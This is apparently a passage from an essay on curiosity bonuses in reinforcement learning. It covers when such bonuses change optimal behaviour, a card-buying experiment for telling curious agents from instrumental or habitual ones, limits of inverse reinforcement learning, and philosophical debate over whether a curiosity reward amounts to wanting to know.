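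Suppose the potential is 2 for every bit the agent has learned and γ is 0.95. When the agent learns its first bit, it receives 0.95 × 2 − 0 = 1.90. If it learns nothing more, it receives 0.95 × 2 − 2 = −0.10 at every later step. The discounted total of these penalties is 0.95 × 0.10 / 0.05 = 1.90, which cancels the bonus. An optimal agent with this bonus therefore makes the same choices as one without it, even though its reward formula refers to information. It will not give up any other reward to get useless information.

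If the agent instead receives 2 per bit and nothing is deducted later, it will give up as much as 2 in other reward for a useless bit, because it keeps the bonus. Lidayan and colleagues point out that ordinary information gain, measured as a fall in uncertainty, has the potential-based form when γ is 1. But without discounting, the final potential doesn't shrink towards zero, so the bonus cancels only if that potential is the same whatever the agent does, for example because the designer resets it to zero. In a ten-step game with no reset, an agent rewarded for information gain keeps the bonus and so has a reason to give up other reward for useless facts.

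Prediction-error bonuses do not cancel in this way. Lidayan and colleagues demonstrated this with a row of eight places and a reward only at the last. In the second and third places, the agent could watch a "television" that moved it to one of those two places at random, so no model could predict the result more than half the time. When the researchers set the bonus to average at least 1 per viewing, the agent reliably learned to keep watching and collected almost no real reward. Like the bicycle, it could keep gaining bonuses by going round in a loop.

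They then replaced the bonus with two potentials, one for being in unfamiliar places and one for the best accuracy the prediction model had reached so far. The agent found the real reward sooner than an agent with no bonus, and kept returning to it.

Some bonuses affect behaviour only during training. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if a bonus is based on a potential that never falls and has an upper limit, its influence on an agent that learns a policy eventually becomes arbitrarily small, because the potential has almost no room left to rise. In a test with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, they used the number of different levers tried so far as the potential. The agent tried more levers than an agent without a bonus, then settled on the rewarding one. Another agent, given a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, kept leaving the rewarding lever to try others. Tests of only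 the trained agents could therefore detect the variety bonus but not the potential-based one.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) offers methods for converting any curiosity bonus into a form that leaves the best policies unchanged. Lidayan and colleagues object that this approach subtracts all of an episode's bonuses at the last step. They argue that what the agent learned in the episode is still valuable afterwards.

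### Rewards per bit and later uses

Even when the agent keeps its bonus, its choices can match those of an agent that only wants to use the information. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, asked which measures of information equal the value of news in some decision problem. They proved that a measure does so exactly when it meets three conditions:

- News that leaves beliefs unchanged contains no information.
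- No piece of news contains a negative amount.
- When two pieces of news arrive one after the other, their order doesn't affect the expected total.

Information gain in bits meets all three. Frankel and Kamenica also describe a matching decision problem, first used for this purpose in 1956. The agent states how likely each outcome is and scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. For a fair coin, it scores log₂ 0.5 = −1 if it hasn't seen the result and 0 if it has. Looking therefore provides 1 bit and raises the score by 1. If each point is worth $2, an agent that cares only about money will value every bit at $2, just like an agent with a bonus of 2 per bit.

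Frankel and Kamenica show that, for questions with two possible answers, information has the same value under a logarithmic score as under a suitable mix of simple choices between two actions, where each choice requires a different level of confidence. An agent preparing for many possible decisions can therefore look as if it were collecting bits, even if it doesn't expect anything as unusual as a logarithmic score.

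Some curiosity rewards are easier than others to distinguish from the value of using information later. Frankel and Kamenica prove that no measure of distance between old and new beliefs can equal the value of news in a decision problem. One such measure is the total absolute change in an agent's probabilities. A reward based on it made Viteri and colleagues' agent prefer three bits one at a time to four bits at once. A single later decision could not explain that preference, because all four bits are at least as useful as three of them. A constant reward per bit can't be identified this way.

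### Three buyers, one price

Suppose three agents can each buy I bits of information at a price c.

- The curious buyer gets a bonus of β per bit, which it keeps. It buys when βI > c.
- The instrumental buyer thinks there is a probability q that it will later have a use for the information worth V. It buys when qV > c.
- The habitual buyer buys whenever it sees the offer, because buying usually paid off during its training.

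Let β = 2, I = 1, q = 0.1 and V = 20, so that βI and qV both equal 2. All three agents buy at a price of 1, but only the habitual buyer does at a price of 3.

Changing the price can therefore expose the habit, but it can't distinguish the curious buyer from the instrumental one, because they make the same choice at every price. More data from the same offer doesn't help either. An agent may also have both motives and so pay up to βI + qV. A limit of 2 would fit an agent with β = 1 and q = 0.05 just as well.

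### A test that separates them

An experimenter has to vary the amount of information, its usefulness and the setting independently to tell the buyers apart. Suppose each round has a new face-down card. Its colour is equally likely to be red or blue, and its shape is equally likely to be a circle or a square. In one round out of ten, the agent later has to guess the colour for a prize of 40. It wins 20 on average if it hasn't seen the card and 40 if it has, so knowing the colour is worth 20 when there is a guess. The shape never affects the prize. The table shows the highest price each agent would pay if it understood the rules.

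| Offer | Curious buyer | Instrumental buyer | Habitual buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 2 | 2 | Any price |
| Colour and shape | 4 | 2 | Any price |
| Colour only, prize raised to 80 | 2 | 4 | Any price |
| Colour only, no more guesses | 2 | 0 | Any price |
| A card it has already seen, no more guesses | 0 | 0 | Any price |
| Colour only, no guesses, in an unfamiliar game | 2 | 0 | Doesn't buy |

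The experimenter can make later use impossible by stopping the guesses and letting the agent learn that they have stopped. Suppose the agent starts with the beliefs it would have after seeing one guess in ten rounds. After n more rounds without a guess, it puts the chance of another at 1/(10 + n), so the instrumental buyer should pay at most 20/(10 + n). This limit is 2 at first, 1 after ten rounds and 0.20 after 90. If the agent still pays 1 after 90 rounds, it is not an instrumental buyer with these beliefs, but it may be paying out of habit.

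A gradual decline in buying is harder to interpret, because a habit can also fade if training continues. It is more informative to freeze the policy and credibly tell the agent that there will be no more guesses. An instrumental buyer should then stop immediately, like the rats that slowed down as soon as they were well fed.

An experimenter can vary the information while holding its use fixed by offering the agent the shape as well as the colour. The shape adds a second bit but doesn't help with the guess. If the agent will pay 4 for both features but only 2 for the colour, the experimenter can rule out a simple habit and an instrumental buyer that knows the shape is useless. An agent that suspects the shape may matter later could also pay more for both, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison after the guesses have stopped. The number of bits depends on the agent's beliefs, so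 the experimenter also needs to ask for its predictions or infer them from its bets.

If an agent stops buying when the price rises above some limit, it isn't just buying whenever it sees the offer. Finding that limit for each offer also lets researchers compare the offers. But an agent trained on prices below 2 may have learned a habit of buying only below 2, so a limit doesn't show that it is weighing the price against anything.

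The uninformative option, a card the agent has already seen, should come with the same button, delay and picture as a new card. A random picture would be a poor control because the agent would learn which picture came up. An agent that gives up as much to see the old card as the new one isn't doing so for information. The language models that kept using a broken search tool might well fail this control.

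To test the agent in an unfamiliar setting, the experimenter changes the game, the wording and the way to buy information, so that nothing resembles an offer from training. Buying in the new setting rules out a habit tied to the old cues. A refusal is harder to interpret, because even a curious agent may not have understood that information was for sale.

An agent could pass every part of the test by paying about 2 per new bit in unfamiliar games where the information has no use, and nothing for what it already knows. This would rule out an instrumental buyer that has understood the rules and a habitual buyer that responds only to familiar cues. But the agent may still believe that the answer will be useful after the experiment. It may also dislike uncertainty, since a penalty for each unknown bit leads to the same purchases. Or it may have learned a very general habit of paying 2 to remove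 each bit of uncertainty, which would produce the same choices as the curious buyer's in every row of the table.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have long studied a similar problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that, in both, many reward functions can explain the same choices.

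The simplest example is a reward that is the same for every action in every state. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such a reward makes all behaviour optimal. Doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is optimal either.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward cannot be detected from behaviour. One agent they consider sometimes makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. Even unlimited data on this agent in one environment leaves two kinds of change undetectable: adding a potential-based bonus, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. If the agent always takes a best action, even more rewards fit its behaviour,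 because it makes no mistakes from which to infer how much worse the other actions are.

This ambiguity is often harmless. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved its measure of route quality by 16–24%. Any reward that ranks the routes correctly is good enough for that purpose. The ambiguity matters more when the goal is to explain why an agent acts or predict what it will do elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward which perfectly fits behaviour in one environment can be arbitrarily wrong in another where the same actions have different effects, at least when rewards may depend on an action's result.

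*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, warns that an inferred reward can also reflect beliefs and constraints that the analyst left out. If an analyst overlooked that the instrumental buyer might expect to use the information later, the best explanation of its purchases would be a bonus of 2 per bit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world, so inferring the beliefs separately isn't straightforward either.

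Varying the conditions makes it much easier to identify an agent's reward if the agent chooses optimally. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers an experimenter who can change the environment and add known rewards to the agent's own. Two rewards that lead to the same best policies in all such tasks can differ only by a constant added to every state. The card test is similar because each row of the table is a different task and the price is a known reward that sets the scale. To apply the result to curiosity, however, the analyst has to count what the agent knows as part of its state.

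All this depends on assuming that the agent is competent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planning rule that turns rewards into actions, and show that any reward can explain any behaviour if the planning rule is chosen to fit. An agent that buys information could, for example, be any of these:

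- An agent that likes information and chooses well.
- An agent that has no preferences and a rule that always says "buy", which is the habitual buyer in its purest form.
- An agent that hates information and always does what it likes least.

Testing the agent in more environments can't show whether it likes information, hates it or has no preferences, because each explanation can be paired with a planning rule that produces the same behaviour in every environment. Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an agent that hates information is about as simple to describe as one that likes it, because reversing both the reward and the planning rule turns one into the other. An agent with no preferences is among the simplest to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires an assumption about how the agent plans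 or what it wants, and that this assumption can't come from observation alone.

This limit applies to inference from behaviour alone. For many artificial agents, researchers can also read the planning rule in the code, as with the maze agents that calculate the intrinsic reward each move will lead to. For an animal, a person or a large neural network, an experimenter can at least check competence on ordinary choices in the same card game, such as whether the agent takes 6 over 5 and guesses red after seeing a red card. An agent that passes could still act against its own preferences only when choosing whether to get information. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for such an agent, but an experimenter would need an independent reason to take the possibility seriously.

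## Whether a curiosity reward amounts to wanting to know

A curiosity-only agent's code specifies its reward formula but doesn't settle whether the agent wants to know anything. That depends on what curiosity is and whether having a reward amounts to having a desire, and philosophers disagree about both.

### An appetite for surprise

*Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) gives the account most favourable to curious machines. It treats curiosity as an appetite for surprise. Animals learn largely by correcting wrong predictions, so they gain knowledge when something surprises them, and an animal that seeks surprise is in effect seeking knowledge. The animal needs only to feel surprise, without having any idea of knowledge, so the account can cover rats that explore fresh bedding before eating, even after a day without food.

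Nagel compares curiosity to thirst. Neurons in the forebrain respond to changes in ion concentration, but the function of thirst is to maintain the whole body's fluid balance. Similarly, the brain detects surprise, which usually means that the animal's knowledge has changed. But an illusion may also be surprising and leave the animal with a false belief.

Nagel uses "knowledge" to mean a mental state that exists only because it is true. AlphaZero can have such states. When it settles on ranking one chess move above the others, it often does so because that move leads to more wins in similar positions, and further training would have corrected the ranking if it didn't. AlphaZero can learn this without curiosity because each game soon produces a result, after about 40 moves per side. Its successor MuZero, trained only on the score, had no points in *Montezuma's Revenge* after a million rounds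 of training, while an average person scores about 4,700. Food in the wild is more like the points in that game than like the results of chess games. Nagel concludes that natural selection would favour animals that pursue knowledge directly and find uses for it later.

Whether existing agents fit this account depends on their reward formula. Nagel thinks static on a screen is unsurprising because nobody expects any particular arrangement of dots. An agent that predicts 0.5 for a coin toss also has no particular expectation, but a squared-error formula rewards it with 0.25 on every toss.

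Nagel accepts that agents can get stuck tossing coins or changing channels, but suggests that foresight should help, since reinforcement learning teaches agents to give up a small surprise now for larger ones later. A coin toss has no consequences, whereas clicking one of Hsee and Ruan's pens shows whether that pen gives shocks, which creates an expectation that could later prove wrong.

For an agent rewarded for prediction error, however, foresight can make the problem worse, because the further ahead the agent looks, the more reward it expects from tossing a coin. If each step of delay makes a reward worth 1% less, tossing a coin forever is worth 0.25/0.01 = 25. That is about 70 times the total reward from the learnable pattern in the two-screen example, which was about 0.35.

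Animals may avoid this trap because, as Nagel notes, they rarely have an easy way to produce random events, so surprise usually leads them to knowledge. That was not so in Bhaskara and Wang's half-random grid, where the agent rewarded for prediction error seems to have sought surprise without wanting knowledge.

Nagel could reply that a signal can misfire and still have a target, as thirst does in some diseases. But thirst has its target because it evolved by keeping animals hydrated, and the agent in the grid has no such history. Its designers' purpose is a poor substitute, since designers often want curiosity only as a means to a high score. Agents rewarded for information gain are better candidates for a desire to know, because their reward stops when there is nothing left to learn.

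### Whether curiosity needs an idea of knowledge

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that most animals could not want knowledge. To want food, an animal must be able to recognise some foods. Similarly, to want knowledge, it needs some concept of knowledge, which bees presumably lack, although they make exploratory flights that look curious. In 2018 Carruthers compared curiosity with fear. A curious animal approaches, looks and sniffs, and ends up knowing something without having knowledge in mind, just as a frightened animal runs away and ends up safe without having safety in mind.

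Carruthers later revised this account, arguing that animals can learn new ways of satisfying their curiosity only if satisfying it is rewarding, so something in the animal must register that it is learning. Suppose a cat meets an unfamiliar mechanical toy. One group of neurons representing a mouse and another representing a ball both become active, but neither becomes dominant. A third group then signals that the toy is unknown, which leads the cat to investigate. The cat doesn't have to understand the signal as being about its own mind.

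On the revised account, curiosity and practical inquiry are not sharply distinct. In both cases the animal's ignorance matters to it, but practical inquiry serves a current goal, while curiosity serves a long-standing interest or value. For example, a park visitor who likes wildlife goes to look at something moving in a tree that someone without that interest would walk past.

In a 2023 lecture, Nagel objected that this makes curiosity a diluted version of ordinary inquiry. The people who clicked the uncertain pens had no evident interest in pens, and octopuses explore plastic toys as often when they are full as when they are hungry. Nagel also doubts that curiosity has to begin with something unexpected. A sealed envelope on the hall table looks the same after three days, but curiosity about its contents keeps growing. And Carruthers sometimes treats any belief that answers the question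 as enough to satisfy curiosity, in which case a false answer would satisfy it as well as a true one.

The pen and octopus cases are good evidence against tying curiosity to particular interests, but weaker evidence for a sharp distinction, because Carruthers could count a general liking for new things as a long-standing value.

Carruthers's signal of ignorance also suggests asking whether an artificial agent's curiosity reward prompts it to investigate. In the 54-environment study, prediction error only reinforces what the agent has just done. The maze agents of Gruaz and colleagues are more like the cat, because they look ahead for intrinsic reward.

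*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* takes Carruthers's approach further. A signal of ignorance directly triggers urges to attend, approach or sniff, and makes these actions seem attractive. The learning that follows is rewarding and weakens the urge, so a young rat explores a new maze less and less as the maze becomes familiar. The rat needs no concepts for this, and a fairly simple machine could meet the same conditions. A mere habit of looking would not meet them, because it would not weaken as the agent learned.

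### A question and its answer

Dennis Whitcomb and Jane Friedman have each argued that curiosity is an attitude towards a question, such as where the hive is or who will win a fight. On Whitcomb's account, a curious person has to understand what the question is about, but doesn't have to be able to imagine the answer that would satisfy their curiosity.

A general surprise bonus isn't tied to any particular question. Suppose looking inside a closed box would give an agent a prediction error of 4, but before it looks, a shelf collapses behind it and produces the same error. The agent earns as much reward from the collapse as it would have from looking in the box. A person who wanted to know what was in the box would still want to know after the shelf collapsed.

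*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* argues that implicit questions explain nothing that the urge to investigate and the reward for learning don't already explain. This is an objection to the possible reply that the agent has an implicit question, namely what will happen if it takes a given action, because its forward model predicts the result of each action and the action tests that prediction.

The paper also objects to the question account itself. Learning often happens by degrees. One landmark would seem to answer the question "what is around here?", yet the young rat keeps exploring. A defender can reply that the real question is more specific, as when a visitor who asks what is nearby at lunchtime means restaurants. The paper accepts this for people but doubts that rats or bees represent such elaborate questions. Someone who sees a bear may also have to weigh curiosity about what it will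 do against fear. This requires the object of curiosity to seem good or bad to some degree, and it is unclear how a question could.

If Whitcomb and Friedman are right, an agent with only a surprise bonus is not curious, however much it explores. A system such as WorldLLM, which forms hypotheses and looks for results they predict badly, is a better candidate for curiosity.

### Stopping once satisfied

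*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) starts from Daniel Berlyne's 1960s distinction between specific exploration, which aims to find out a particular thing, and diversive exploration, which aims to relieve boredom or increase stimulation. Berlyne thought the motives for diversive exploration were quite different from curiosity. A reward for any kind of surprise seems closer to diversive exploration.

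Ady and colleagues draw five properties of specific curiosity from research on people and other animals. The table's last column applies them to an agent rewarded only for prediction error.

| Property | In a curious person | In the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Directedness | Takes steps to find out a particular thing | Goes where similar actions have surprised it before |
| Cessation when satisfied | Loses interest in the question after learning the answer | Loses interest gradually as its predictions improve, but not in noise |
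| Voluntary exposure | Seeks out things that raise questions, such as mystery novels | Seeks surprising results, with no earlier stage of having a question |
| Transience | Drops the question when distracted | Has no question to drop |
| Coherent long-term learning | Tends to ask about things related to existing knowledge | Gets no extra reward for such connections |

Their example of cessation comes from a Father Brown story by G. K. Chesterton. A reader reads about a dark splash on a white wall and wonders how it got there. On the next page, a waiter explains that two clergymen threw soup. The reader then reads on and has no wish to reread the explanation.

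An agent with an ordinary surprise bonus would get its reward on the page with the explanation, so the page's learned value would rise and the agent would tend to return until the page stopped being surprising. Ady and colleagues call such rewards reactive because the agent can receive them only after making an observation, when the observation is no longer new. An agent can also use up all the reward near the edge of the area it knows and then leave without exploring beyond it.

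An agent that returns to a place may have more to learn there, so going back is not always a failure to stop. Similarly, someone who hears a floorboard creak may step on it again to check whether their weight caused the noise. One creak can't settle that question, so the person stays curious until several tries give the same result.

Ady and colleagues built a simple reinforcement-learning agent with three of the five properties, modelled on a reader who finishes a book and goes back to the bookshop for another. But they wrote some of the agent's rules by hand, including the one for recognising that there is something it doesn't know, so the agent did not come up with its own questions.

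They also acknowledge that few studies have tested whether people's curiosity stops when they learn the answer. In one that did, people saw a blurred picture, and those who then saw the clear version reported less curiosity than those who did not. With so little evidence about people, it would be premature to deny that a machine is curious just because it lacks one of the five properties.

### From reward to desire

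An agent may not want information even if its reward is exactly the information it gains.

The entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the action-based theory as the most widely held. On this theory, to want tea is to be disposed to get oneself some. Pleasant thoughts about tea often accompany the desire but are not part of it. An agent that is disposed to get information therefore wants information, however training produced the disposition.

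According to the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, to want something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward, which means that representing it as having happened helps produce a signal that drives learning. In people, this signal involves dopamine. On this theory, desire normally causes action and pleasure, but neither is what makes it a desire.

This definition does not require a brain, and a curiosity-only agent seems to fit it well during training. In the 54-environment study, the agent is rewarded for screens it predicts badly, so it would intrinsically desire outcomes that it predicts badly. It would not intrinsically desire points or survival, and it would desire knowledge only if Nagel's argument applies to it.

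The main difficulty is that the reward may only shape the policy. In that study, a separate part of the system computes the reward, so if "the agent" means the policy alone, it never represents anything as a reward. The whole system does have a learning signal, but that signal disappears when the researchers freeze the policy. On Schroeder's theory the desire for surprise then disappears too, while the action-based theory implies no change, because the agent plays exactly as before.

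Schroeder's defenders could point out that people still have desires in dreamless sleep, when no learning signal about those desires is active, and argue that it is enough if the signal would return in the right circumstances. This argument may apply to an agent whose training is only paused, but it doesn't apply to one whose forward model the researchers have deleted, because nothing is left that could produce the signal.

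In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx separates reward from desire differently. In animals and people, reward signals are evidence about a deeper quantity, basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and increase. The mind uses them as it uses the signal reaching the retina to judge how far away an object is. A pleasant jolt of surprise could then be evidence that finding out is worthwhile, and the person would want to find out rather than to have more jolts. This account is harder to apply to a curiosity-only agent, because standard reinforcement learning treats a single number as both the evidence and the target.

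### Curious behaviour without a desire to know

Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people confuse three things: curiosity as something we enjoy and value for itself, curiosity as a drive that evolution gave us, and the behaviour that helps a mind understand the world. A capable AI will need the behaviour, which involves noticing when something surprises it and investigating until it has an explanation. This does not mean the AI will value curiosity for itself, and Soares suspects it won't.

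Soares compares this with survival. A machine that has to fetch coffee can't do so if a truck hits it, so it can reject plans that involve walking in front of trucks without fearing death. It can likewise investigate a confusing result because doing so serves its goal. This argument is about minds with a goal other than curiosity. A curiosity-only agent has no other training reward, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. The trained policy may still explore without valuing what it finds.

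One commenter on the post replies that powerful AI systems will have curiosity drives by default, unless their designers work hard to prevent it. The commenter grants that a superintelligent planner could work out when it needs information, but argues that a system must first become that capable, and that a curiosity drive is an effective way to improve its abilities through free play. Results from *Montezuma's Revenge* give this argument some support, since agents trained only on the score made no progress.

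Another commenter doubts that such a drive is necessary. A young animal has to learn for itself within one lifetime, but copies of a machine can share everything they experience, and designers can train them on records of what people have already tried. Each copy could commit to a different theory of the world and act on it until it succeeds or fails. The group would then explore a great deal, even though no copy looked for information. An agent trained to explore only as much as is useful could also look curious without valuing information for its own sake.

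The reply about defaults is most plausible as a prediction about training. Designers may well reward curiosity because it speeds learning, but the trained agent need not end up with a desire to know. Some curiosity bonuses speed learning without changing which choices are best, so an ideal agent trained with them would not give up anything to learn useless facts.

But a desire can be intrinsic even if its origin is instrumental. A third commenter accepts that their aversion to death evolved because it helped people pass on their genes. Knowing this doesn't remove the aversion, and having a million offspring would not make the commenter content to die. Similarly, an agent might come to want knowledge for its own sake even if its designers rewarded curiosity only to raise the agent's score.

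### What a payment would add

A curiosity-only agent has no money to give up, but designers could train an agent on money plus a lasting bonus of 2 for every bit it learns, then freeze its policy. That agent would pass the whole card test, paying up to 2 for each new bit, even a useless one.

| View | What the payments suggest | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based theory | The agent wants information | Whether it finds new ways to get information when the old ones stop working |
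| Schroeder | Information probably produced reward during training | Whether getting information still produces a learning signal |
| Nagel | News attracts the agent | Whether it prefers patterns it can learn to endless coin tosses |
| Carruthers | Investigating seems worth the price to it | Whether a signal of ignorance prompts the purchase and weakens as it learns |
| Whitcomb and Friedman | The agent will pay for answers | Whether it would accept an equally informative fact about something else |
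| Soares | The agent may value information for itself | Whether it understands that the information is useless |

The test for Whitcomb and Friedman could use two cards. The experimenter shows the agent one edge of the first card, to give it a reason to wonder about that card's colour, and then offers it one bit about either card on the same terms. If the agent has no preference, it is collecting bits, whichever card they describe. If it keeps choosing the first card, it may have a question about that card, although seeing the edge may just have drawn its attention there.

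Carruthers's view also makes the costed-information test less decisive. If curiosity is inquiry that serves long-standing interests, a person who gives something up to learn a fact because facts of that kind have always mattered to them may want to know it both for its own sake and for its use.

The action-based theory and Schroeder's theory conflict even when the facts are clear. Suppose the designers make two copies of the trained agent, freeze one and let the other keep learning with its bonus. On the day of the test, both pay 2 for a new bit. Both copies want the information according to the action-based theory, but on Schroeder's theory only the learning copy does, and the frozen copy has a disposition left over from training.

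If the designers then remove the bonus, the learning copy loses money on every purchase and gradually stops buying, while the frozen copy keeps buying. The frozen copy has the more lasting desire to know according to the action-based theory, but according to Schroeder's theory it has had no desire to know since the designers froze it.
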